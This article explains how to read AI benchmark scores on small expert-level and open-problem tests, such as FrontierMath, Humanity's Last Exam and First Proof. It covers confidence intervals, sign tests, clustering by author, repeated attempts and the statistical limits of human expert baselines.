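# Evaluating AI systems on problems only a handful of experts can solve

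## What does a benchmark score normally mean?

Developers and outside testers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called items, with a scoring rule, that a tester gives to several AI systems. Usually the tester marks each response against an answer key, the list of reference answers, and the score is the percentage of items the system gets right. Well-known benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have used school arithmetic, exam questions and short programming tasks. Many people can do such problems and check one another's answers. The leading systems now get nearly all of them right, so test makers have moved on to questions for specialists, then to problems that only a handful of people can solve, and in 2026 to problems that nobody had solved. The usual ways of reading a score come from the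 easier tests and depend on conditions that harder problems often don't meet.

### The error bar and what it assumes

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a system gets 800 of them right, a score of 80%. Had the test maker happened to write a different 1,000 questions of the same kind, the score would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error is the estimated spread of a score over such repeated samples. For a proportion p measured on n items it is

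√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the customary 95% interval, here 77.5% to 82.5%. Because n sits under a square root, a tester who wants to halve the error needs four times as many items.

Pollsters have long used this formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out what it means for language models, at a time when most published scores had no error bar. Miller assumes that the items in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of possible items. This collection is called a super-population or, in Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a "question universe". The tester wants to know the average score a system would earn across all of it.

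So the error bar describes uncertainty about a wider ability. It does not describe uncertainty about the 1,000 items themselves, since the system got 800 of those right and anyone can count them. It might get 790 or 810 on a second attempt (an attempt is one run of a system on one item under a stated budget of time, tokens or money), because language models choose their words partly at random. Miller keeps the two kinds of variation apart by writing the score on item i as

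sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the average that the system would reach on that item over endless attempts and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. Repeated attempts shrink only the luck. In one of Miller's worked examples, where the chance of success varies evenly from zero to one across items, luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The other third comes from the choice of items, and only more items can reduce it. That matters a good deal for a test with ten items, which a tester can rerun cheaply but cannot easily lengthen.

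The formula also requires the draws to be independent. MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has 2,500 items but 250 distinct problems, each in several languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. When Miller treated each problem and its translations as one cluster, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering roughly tripled the standard error.

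Clustering is a problem that statisticians know how to correct. The supposition of a random draw is more awkward, because nobody has a question universe to draw from and people simply write the items they can think of. For school arithmetic this fiction probably does little harm: another team could write another thousand questions and get much the same result. It becomes harder to defend when the items are few, come from a few authors, or owe their place in the test to having defeated earlier AI systems. (Small tests have a separate difficulty with the normal curve behind the 95% interval, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider unsuitable for them.)

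### The people behind a score

Every benchmark needs people to write the items, supply the answer key, take the test, and grade the responses or write a program that does. The scores of the people who take the test provide a human baseline for interpreting an AI's score on the same items.

For school arithmetic, four groups who have never met could share this work, and their independence protects the result. Suppose a writer gives a wrong reference answer for one item in ten, and a separate checker misses one in ten of those mistakes. One item in a hundred then stays wrong. If the checker trained with the writer, reads the same papers and makes the same mistakes, the figure rises back towards one in ten. A human expert who shares the mistake also gains a point in the baseline, while an AI system with the correct answer loses one, so a single misunderstanding distorts both scores. The standard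 error doesn't account for any of this and would look just as small as before.

The four jobs are harder to keep separate when fewer people can solve the problems, and since about 2023 fewer people have been able to solve each new generation of tests.

### From graduate questions to open problems

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", consists of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of them right. Skilled outsiders got 34%, with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Random guessing would give 25%. The people who can solve GPQA are therefore those with doctoral training in the field, which is still a large group. Even so, the experts who confirmed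 the answer key cannot also provide the human baseline for Diamond, the subset testers mostly use. It contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so the checkers have a perfect score on it by construction.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew on a much wider range of experts. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in over a hundred subjects, and the published samples include category theory, the tail muscles of hummingbirds and the syllables of Biblical Hebrew. A specialist in the contributor's subfield can solve a typical question, but no one person could solve more than a small part of the exam. Some questions come from the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders find hard to check against the literature. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers did not expect them to verify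 a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The answer key for the harder questions therefore depended largely on whoever wrote them, at least until later audits. The last of these audits put the rate of disagreement among experts at 15.4%.

The exam also shows that a real test can be far from a random sample of questions. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models had failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple choice. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. They are at best a sample of the questions that a few 2024 models could not answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at launch were partly by design. A newer model's lead over those early models is therefore partly a result of how the organisers picked the questions.

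In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems from a collaboration of over 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of them. They also published the reactions of two winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics. Terence Tao thought that solving the problems would take a real expert in the area or, failing that, someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps with help from AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at, none of which was really in his area.

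The base set is now called Tiers 1–3. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. Every answer is a number or another object that a program can compare with the answer key, so grading doesn't require an expert. Getting the key right still does, and in June 2026 Epoch AI had to deal with errors in 42% of the problems.

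Tier 4 is a smaller, harder set, with 43 problems since that update. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of the original 50 as short research projects by professors and postdocs, some of which might resist AI "for decades". The people who can solve one are, roughly, researchers at that level who work in the relevant area of mathematics. The AI system the paper is named after solved 23 of 48 in May 2026, before the corrections.

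*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten questions from the authors' ongoing mathematical research. Most came from lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The authors had solved each question but had not published the proof, so at the time of testing they were the only people known to be able to solve it, though close colleagues presumably could with some effort. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and the authors declined to call their ten a benchmark, partly because there were too few.

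A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so an expert has to read it. For the second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) recruited 30 specialists as referees to read and grade written solutions as they would for a journal. Each problem's author did or influenced all four jobs. The author wrote the problem and its reference proof, and estimated its difficulty, for instance from the time the solution had taken. That estimate is the nearest thing the test has to a human baseline. The author also suggested the expert who checked the reference proof and the candidates from whom the organisers chose the referees for the AI solutions.

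It is hard to see who else could have named the right people. The organisers also hid each AI system's identity behind an animal name, obtained at least two reports on every solution and told referees to make their own judgments. These precautions guard against favouritism and individual carelessness, but much less against a belief that a whole subfield shares, such as trust in a published theorem that turns out to have a gap.

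Some tests go beyond lemmas and use open problems, which nobody had solved when the test maker chose them. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. There is no answer key, and the human baseline is zero by definition. The grading is done by a verifier, a computer program that can check a proposed solution without knowing one in advance. Here it checks proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The expert's main remaining job is to choose the problems, and Epoch AI calls Bloom's choice highly subjective and warns against treating the list as a sample of all mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on conjectures sampled at random from a collection that human mathematicians have made, which restores something like a real super-population.

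AI scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. In the table below, the later scores for GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4 come from the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 result and the early Tier 4 result come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Erdős result comes from Epoch AI's announcement of that benchmark, and the First Proof result comes from Howlett (2026), *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

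| Test | Items | Early score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 39% (GPT-4, at release) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 8.0% (o1, January 2025) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 295 | under 2% (six models, November 2024) | 87% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | under 10% (Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
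| First Proof, second batch | 10 | – | six or seven solved (best system, June 2026) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | – | 3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Two of the tests are partly public. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems, which bears on how to read OpenAI's own figure for Tier 4. That figure matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, so each problem counts for 2.4 percentage points. GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading systems. On 1 September 2026, the top two entries in *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the independent tester Vals AI, scored 95.45% and 95.20%, a gap of half a question. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

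### What a new test has to give up

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Epoch AI concluded from this that the familiar recipe for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. The recipe called for text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that take an expert no more than several hours, and that experts do better than AI. Epoch AI argues that a new test must drop at least one of these four requirements.

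A test maker who doesn't limit tasks to text can use pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best managed around 40%, while people seemed to need well under half an hour for the task. If tasks can be long, models can play long runs of a card game or write a compiler as efficient as the ones programmers commonly use. If grading doesn't have to be easy, the test maker can use existing judges, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. If people don't have to outperform the models, the test can include problems that people have tried and failed to solve, as long as a program can check the answers.

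These options make very different demands on specialists. Almost anyone can write, solve and check a furniture puzzle, so the four jobs stay separate, but the puzzle measures visual reasoning and is weak evidence of ability in research mathematics. A test maker who gives up easy grading to measure research needs more experts. First Proof, for example, used 30 referees for ten problems. Giving up the requirement that humans outperform AI saves most of that labour, but the test then has no human baseline and can include only questions whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI concedes that a simple accuracy score may not suit such tests, and proposes treating each problem as a case study.

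## How much can ten or seventy problems show?

The second batch of First Proof had ten problems, and FrontierMath Erdős has 68. Other tests at this level are about as short. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions two other collections of open problems, with 101 and 50 entries. These tests are short partly because expert labour is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a legal benchmark of 510 contracts, which law students and experienced attorneys annotated at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. In research mathematics, more money may not help much, because suitable questions arise so rarely.

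A problem also becomes less useful once somebody publishes a solution, because later models may learn it in training. According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the benchmark's 68 Erdős problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, about two months after launch. Comparing a model trained on those solutions with older models would be fair only on the remaining 51. Larger benchmarks can also have very few problems in some categories. FrontierMath began with about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three.

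### Error bars that come out too short

The usual 95% interval assumes that the average follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for the average of many independent draws, almost regardless of how the individual draws are distributed, but ten draws may be too few.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how badly the interval performs on short tests. They picked 100 true success rates at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they simulated a system taking 200 tests at each length of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. Since they knew the true rates, they could calculate the interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

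At 100 items, the normal interval contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, which many readers could accept. At ten items, a direct calculation under the same assumptions gives a coverage of only about 77%. Most of the shortfall comes from scores of 0 and 10. If every success rate is equally likely, so is every score from 0 to 10, and the system gets nothing right or everything right in two cases out of eleven. In those cases, the term p(1 − p) in the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

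When a score is close to 0% or 100%, the interval has a different fault and extends past that limit. On a 68-item test, this happens to any system that solves one, two or three problems.

A popular alternative is the bootstrap. The tester draws many new samples from the test items, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies. If a system fails all ten problems, every new sample also consists of ten failures, so the bootstrap shows no variation. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same conclusion from separate simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that is a judgment loosely based on the simulations. Under that rule, the ten problems of First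 Proof would get no error bar.

### Two intervals that hold up

The trouble with the normal interval is that it computes the standard error from the observed score, as if that score were the truth. The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927. Write p̂ for the observed score, p for the unknown true rate and n for the number of items. Wilson's interval contains every p that would make the observed score unsurprising, judged by the standard error which that p implies:

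|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The terms in z² pull the centre towards 50% and keep the width above zero even when p̂ is 0 or 1.

The other remedy is Bayesian. The tester begins by treating every success rate as equally plausible and updates on the results. After s successes on n items, the plausibility of each rate follows a standard curve known as the Beta distribution,

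Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s),

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Statisticians call this combination of a Beta curve for the rate and a binomial count of successes the Beta-binomial model. In the simulations, both this interval and Wilson's stayed close to the promised coverage at every test length.

The next table applies all three formulas to a few scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems on FrontierMath Erdős and 40 of 41 on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4. The best system in First Proof's second batch solved seven of ten by the more generous count.

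| Score | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Beta-binomial interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| 7 of 10 | 41.6% to 98.4% | 39.7% to 89.2% | 39.0% to 89.1% |
| 2 of 68 | −1.1% to 7.0% | 0.8% to 10.1% | 0.9% to 10.1% |
| 40 of 41 | 92.8% to 102.3% | 87.4% to 99.6% | 87.4% to 99.4% |

For a score of 2 out of 68, the normal interval includes negative success rates, which are impossible, and excludes rates of 7% to 10%, which are quite compatible with the result. Epoch AI draws its error bars one standard error either side of the score, so this bar would run from about 1% to 5%. Even where the normal curve fits well, such a bar contains the true success rate only about two-thirds of the time.

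A score of zero deserves its own calculation, because the reader usually wants just an upper limit. A system with a true rate of p fails ten independent items with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So a system that can solve 26% of such problems will fail all ten one time in twenty. (This 26% limit is a little lower than the 27.8% in the table because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.) For the four systems that solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, the same formula gives an upper limit of 4.3%, above GPT-6 Astra's score of 2.9%.

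### Nine out of ten against seven out of ten

Suppose system A solves nine of ten problems and system B solves seven of the same ten. Only the problems that one system solves and the other fails help to decide which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of those problems would be equally likely to favor A or B, which is the idea behind the sign test.

These scores allow two possibilities. If B also failed the one problem that A failed, then A won two problems and lost none. The chance that two coin tosses come out the same way is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. If B solved that problem, then A won three and lost one, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in four tosses is 0.625. Researchers usually require this probability, called p, to be less than 0.05, and both results are far above that.

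If system A solves k problems that system B misses, and B solves none that A misses, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. This gives 0.063 for five problems and 0.031 for six, so A needs at least six to get below 0.05, for example by scoring nine against B's three. If B solves one problem that A misses, A needs eight that B misses. A ten-problem test therefore can't separate two systems that both do well on it, whatever the true difference between them.

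A sign test on ten items also misses large differences most of the time. If A's true success rate is 90%, B's is 70%, and their successes are independent, the test will find a significant difference in about one in fifty random sets of ten items. For an 80% chance of finding one, the tester needs around 70 items. FrontierMath Erdős has roughly that many, but nearly all the systems fail nearly all its problems, so there are hardly any disagreements to count. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 there by two problems to none, which gives a p of 0.5.

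Real tests provide similar evidence. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used large benchmarks with published results for hundreds of models to check whether a small selection of the questions would rank pairs of models in the same order as the full set. They called a selection reliable for a given score gap if it got the order right at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no selection method was reliable for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with about 12,000 questions. Ranking models with similar scores often took as many as 250 questions. These methods could use earlier models' results on the full benchmark to choose questions, whereas a ten-problem research test has no larger set to choose from.

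### When problems share an author

All these calculations treat the problems as independent of one another, but expert problems seldom are. A mathematician who contributes five problems will probably build them on a few favourite techniques, and a system that has mastered those techniques may solve all five.

Seven of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. They think it possible that one new insight could settle all seven, though it would surprise them. Three more problems concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. A disproof counts as a solution, so a proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three conjectures and earn three points out of 68, more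 than GPT-6 Astra's whole score.

Survey researchers measure the damage with the design effect. For clusters of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ within each cluster, it is

1 + ρ(m − 1),

and dividing the number of items by it gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. Take 40 problems, five from each of eight authors, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 40 problems are worth about 18. Around a score of 50%, the standard error rises from 8 points to 12.

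In practice nobody knows ρ, and the clustered standard error that Miller recommends works from the results themselves. Let y_it be 1 if the system solves item i of cluster t and 0 if not, let ȳ be the overall score, and let N be the number of items. Then

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/N²) Σ_t Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (y_it − ȳ)(y_jt − ȳ)].

Each product involves two items from the same cluster and is positive when the system solves both or fails both. The error is therefore larger when results within a cluster tend to match.

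This works well with many clusters but can go badly wrong with few. Apart from a small correction, the expression under the root is the sum of the squared differences between the number of problems solved in each cluster and the number expected from the overall score. Suppose two authors wrote five problems each and the system solves three of each author's five. Neither cluster differs from the average, so the standard error drops from about 16 points to about 5. The estimate of the system's ability now appears three times as precise because the system happened to score the same on both authors' problems, but the tester has learned nothing about how it would do on a third author's problems.

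*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports from the econometrics literature that clustered standard errors are also too small on average when there are few clusters, and that the usual minimum is about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Few expert benchmarks have 50 authors, and a ten-item test can't have more than ten clusters of any kind.

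Bowyer and colleagues' alternative is to extend the Beta-binomial model. The system has an overall rate θ, and its rate in each cluster varies around θ by an amount that depends on a second unknown, d. The number of correct answers Y_t among the N_t items in a cluster then follows

Y_t ~ BetaBinomial(N_t, dθ, d(1 − θ)),

where a small d means that clusters differ a lot. In their simulations of clustered tests, only this model's intervals had the right coverage at every test length. The contest was somewhat favourable to it, because they generated the data from the same model that they used for the analysis. They also tried cases in which the two differed, and it generally still did no worse than the normal interval. With two or three authors, though, the results can say very little about d, and the width of the interval will depend mostly on what the tester assumed beforehand.

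Uncertainty is harder to estimate when one person chose all the problems. Bloom expects that any other mathematician would have made a different list of Erdős problems. If each curator's list counts as a cluster, the benchmark contains only one, and no formula can estimate from it how much the scores would change under another curator.

### What more attempts can repair

How much further attempts at the same problems help depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides it as follows:

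total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Miller distinguishes two kinds of variation, one from the choice of problems and one from luck on a given attempt. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models.

In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from zero to one across problems, a test of ten problems with one attempt at each has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at each problem would remove the variance between attempts and reduce the standard error to 9 points.

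Real systems' results can vary less between runs than that example supposes, and repetition then helps less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so there was little variation to average out. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

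They also calculated how many attempts per problem give the most precision for a fixed budget. On their data, the best number is about 0.53√(c_p/c_g), where c_p is the price of adding one checked problem and c_g is the price of one attempt. If a new problem costs as much as 100 attempts, that comes to about five attempts per problem. These figures come from one benchmark, run at a low randomness setting, and a test with more problems of medium difficulty would gain more from repeated attempts.

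Wang's own results are more encouraging, because they concern differences between models on the same items. Similar models tend to find the same problems hard. Subtracting one model's result from the other's, problem by problem, cancels most of that shared difficulty, and much of what remains is luck, which repetition can reduce. Wang gives rough figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them:

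| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, many attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

With ten problems instead of 164, these numbers would be about four times as large, so the best method would need a difference of 8 to 16 points, if the normal curve still applied. That is a real improvement on the sign test with single attempts, but it requires results for each problem from two similar models.

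Pairing and repetition don't correct for a biased choice of problems. If all ten problems favor systems trained on a certain kind of algebra, these methods only measure that advantage more precisely. They don't correct a faulty answer key either, and running a hundred attempts at five problems written by one author doesn't broaden the test beyond those five problems.

### When the listed problems are the target

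One can fairly object that much of this misses the point of testing AI on famous problems. Mathematicians want to know whether the sunflower conjecture, which is on Bloom's list, is true. They don't care about it as a random draw from an imagined population of Erdős problems. On this view, if the problems on a list matter in themselves, there is no reason for its score to have a sampling error.

If a claim is only about the problems tested, the score shouldn't carry any uncertainty from the choice of problems. Wang accepts this for important open problems, where he says nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved it, and for a driving test whose questions are public. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, extends it to any report of performance on a fixed, published benchmark and to comparisons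 of two models on the same problems. In a February 2026 announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST calls the score on the listed problems "benchmark accuracy" and the score over all similar problems "generalized accuracy". It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

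The two targets can need very different error bars. Imagine a system that always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the other 50. It scores 50% on every run, so there is no uncertainty about its score on this list, yet the usual formula gives a standard error of 5 points. For the fixed list the right formula is

SE_fixed = (1/N) √[Σ p_i(1 − p_i)],

where p_i is the system's chance of solving problem i in one attempt. Only luck is left in it. In the programming study, Zhou and colleagues found that an interval which treated all 495 runs of a model as independent was about twice too wide for the fixed list and about twice too narrow for new problems.

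A tester who makes a single attempt at each problem can't estimate p_i, and so can't compute this error. Adamczewski and Bloom did make further attempts with GPT-6 Astra besides the official run, using various budgets and settings. Of the two problems it solved in the official run, the system solved one in six attempts out of six and the other in four out of four, and all ten solutions cost less than the official limit of $300. It solved three other problems in only some attempts, and each of those solutions cost more than $300. Another official run would therefore very likely have solved the same two again. For this system, on these 68 problems and with this budget, the result of two solved is much more reliable than an interval of 0.8% to 10% suggests.

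The failures are less conclusive. Three failed attempts at a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, by the same calculation as for 0 of 10. Pooling attempts across problems gives a tighter limit. GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, which puts its average chance of success per attempt below about 1.7%. One success in a fresh run over those 56 problems would not be surprising, but five would. The other four systems had only one attempt at each problem. A single failure is compatible with almost any success rate, so even on the fixed list it is unclear whether Claude Fable 5.1 would have solved one of the two problems on a second try.

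It also matters whether an evaluation measures a system's average success or what it can eventually solve. In one of Wang's examples, a system solves any problem one time in ten, while a rival always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The rival has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But with enough attempts and a program to recognise correct solutions, the first system eventually solves every problem, while the rival still solves only half. For open problems, people often care about the eventual total, which is harder to bound. Ye shows that repeated runs give only a lower limit on the share of problems a system could ever solve, because the system may still have a small chance of solving a problem it has always failed.

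The objection no longer holds once a claim goes beyond the list, as claims easily do. Adamczewski and Bloom divide the $300 budget by the 3% success rate, get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, and suggest that this may be modest for an important open problem. For this run, the figure is simple arithmetic, since 68 attempts at $300 each come to about $20,000 for two solutions. The cost of solving the next important problem is less certain, because the success rate lies somewhere between 0.8% and 10.1%, which puts the expected cost between about $3,000 and $37,000. Even that range applies only to problems that resemble the ones Bloom picked.

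## What is "expert level" when few experts were measured?

A claim that an AI system has reached expert level depends on two measurements, one of the system and one of the experts. The expert measurement often has the larger error, because a tester can run a system a hundred times over a weekend but may find only three people who can do the problems and have the time.

### One, two or three experts

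If a single expert scores 35%, nobody can tell from that score how much experts differ. A second expert makes it possible to compute a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, but the result is nearly worthless. Suppose that experts' scores follow a normal curve and that n of them show a standard deviation of s. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation then runs from

s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅],

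where the two χ² terms are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for sums of squared deviations. The table gives this interval for a few group sizes, along with the usual 95% interval for the experts' average, which comes from Student's t distribution.

| Experts | True standard deviation, as a multiple of s | Interval for the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
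| 1 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | ± 9.0 s |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | ± 2.5 s |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | ± 1.2 s |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | ± 0.7 s |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | ± 0.4 s |

Suppose two experts score 30% and 40%. Their average is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from −29% to 99%, which covers almost every possible score. If a third expert scores 35%, the interval shrinks to between 23% and 47%. Most of the gain comes from a better estimate of how much experts' scores vary, because two experts can easily get similar scores by luck.

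Two experts' scores give a narrower interval if the tester already knows how much experts' scores vary. If large groups of experts on similar tests usually show a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the pair runs from 21% to 49%. But this assumes that scores vary as much in a field with hardly any experts as in fields with plenty.

### When every living expert took the test

Now suppose that only five people in the world can solve a certain kind of problem, and that all five take the test. When survey statisticians sample n people from a population of N, they multiply the standard error by

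√(1 − n/N).

The factor is 0.63 when three of the five experts are measured and zero when all five are. The baseline then appears perfectly precise, even though five people are too few for almost any other statistical purpose.

If only five experts exist and they score 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, their average on that test is 30%, with no sampling error because everyone was tested. The average could still vary between tests, since the same five people might do better or worse on another day. If a retest typically moved each person's score by 5 points, it would move the average by about 5/√5, or 2.2 points.

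The tester might also have in mind the experts who could have existed if other students had entered the field or other laboratories had won the grants. The five experts are then a sample from a super-population of possible experts, much as Miller treats benchmark items as a sample of possible items. On that view, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from 20% to 40%.

Which of these is right depends on the claim. Checking whether an AI system outscores the specialists a government could consult today requires only the day-to-day variation. A forecast about the specialists of 2035 requires the super-population, along with some reason to think that they will resemble today's. If a tester reports "30% ± 3.5" without naming the target, readers can't tell which group the range describes. Testing each person once also can't separate lasting differences between people from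 luck on the day. That would require retesting some of them with fresh questions. With so few people, it is simplest to publish every individual score.

### The best expert, and experts who trained together

Many claims compare an AI system with the best human expert instead of the average one. The best score in a group tends to rise with the size of the group, even if the experts are no better. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for five experts and 2.25 for fifty. For experts who average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 42% for the best of five and 52% for the best of fifty. An AI system that scores 47% would therefore probably be "better than the best expert" if five experts were tested, but not if fifty were.

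*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret research experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. Its organisers recruited 24 researchers, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two attempt each task. With two attempts, the expected baseline is 0.56 standard deviations above the average attempt, and with three it is 0.85. There is good reason to want a strong baseline, but an AI system's single attempt is not comparable with the best of two or three human attempts.

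The same group of experts can yield different baselines, depending on how their results are summarized. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two baselines from 19 scientists with PhDs who answered questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The median scientist scored 42%, and the scientists' consensus scored 54%. A system that scored 48% would beat the first baseline but not the second.

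Experts in a small field have often had the same teachers and read the same papers, so their results are correlated. The design effect for problems by one author applies to people too. If any two experts' scores have a correlation of r, then n experts carry the information of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten experts with r = 0.3 count as 2.7, and no number of them can ever count as more than 1/r, or 3.3.

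Experts with the same training tend to score alike, which makes the group look consistent and the error bar short. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.3. This problem can't be detected from the group's scores alone, so estimating how far the group is from the rest of the profession requires testing experts from other schools.

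### Three baselines and their conditions

On GPQA, experts in the relevant field scored 65%, 31 points more than outsiders, who scored 34%. Some of the experts' errors were slips. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the experts' score at 74% after discounting errors that they identified themselves.

The 65% combines the scores of experts answering questions in their own fields, with chemists on chemistry and physicists on physics, so it is not any one scientist's score on the whole test. If the questions were split evenly among three sciences, a specialist who scored 65% in their own field and did as well as the outsiders in the other two would score about 44% overall. The best model of late 2023 scored 39%, well below the experts' combined score but not far below this hypothetical specialist's.

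FrontierMath got a human baseline on 30 March 2025, when mathematicians competed in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, the organisers invited applications and reserved the right to choose among them. About forty people took part, some of them undergraduates with strong competition records and others with graduate training in a relevant subject. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write programs, but could not use generative AI or get outside help.

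The teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Combined, they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 22%, or five problems, all of which at least one team had also solved. It therefore scored higher than the average team but lower than the teams combined.

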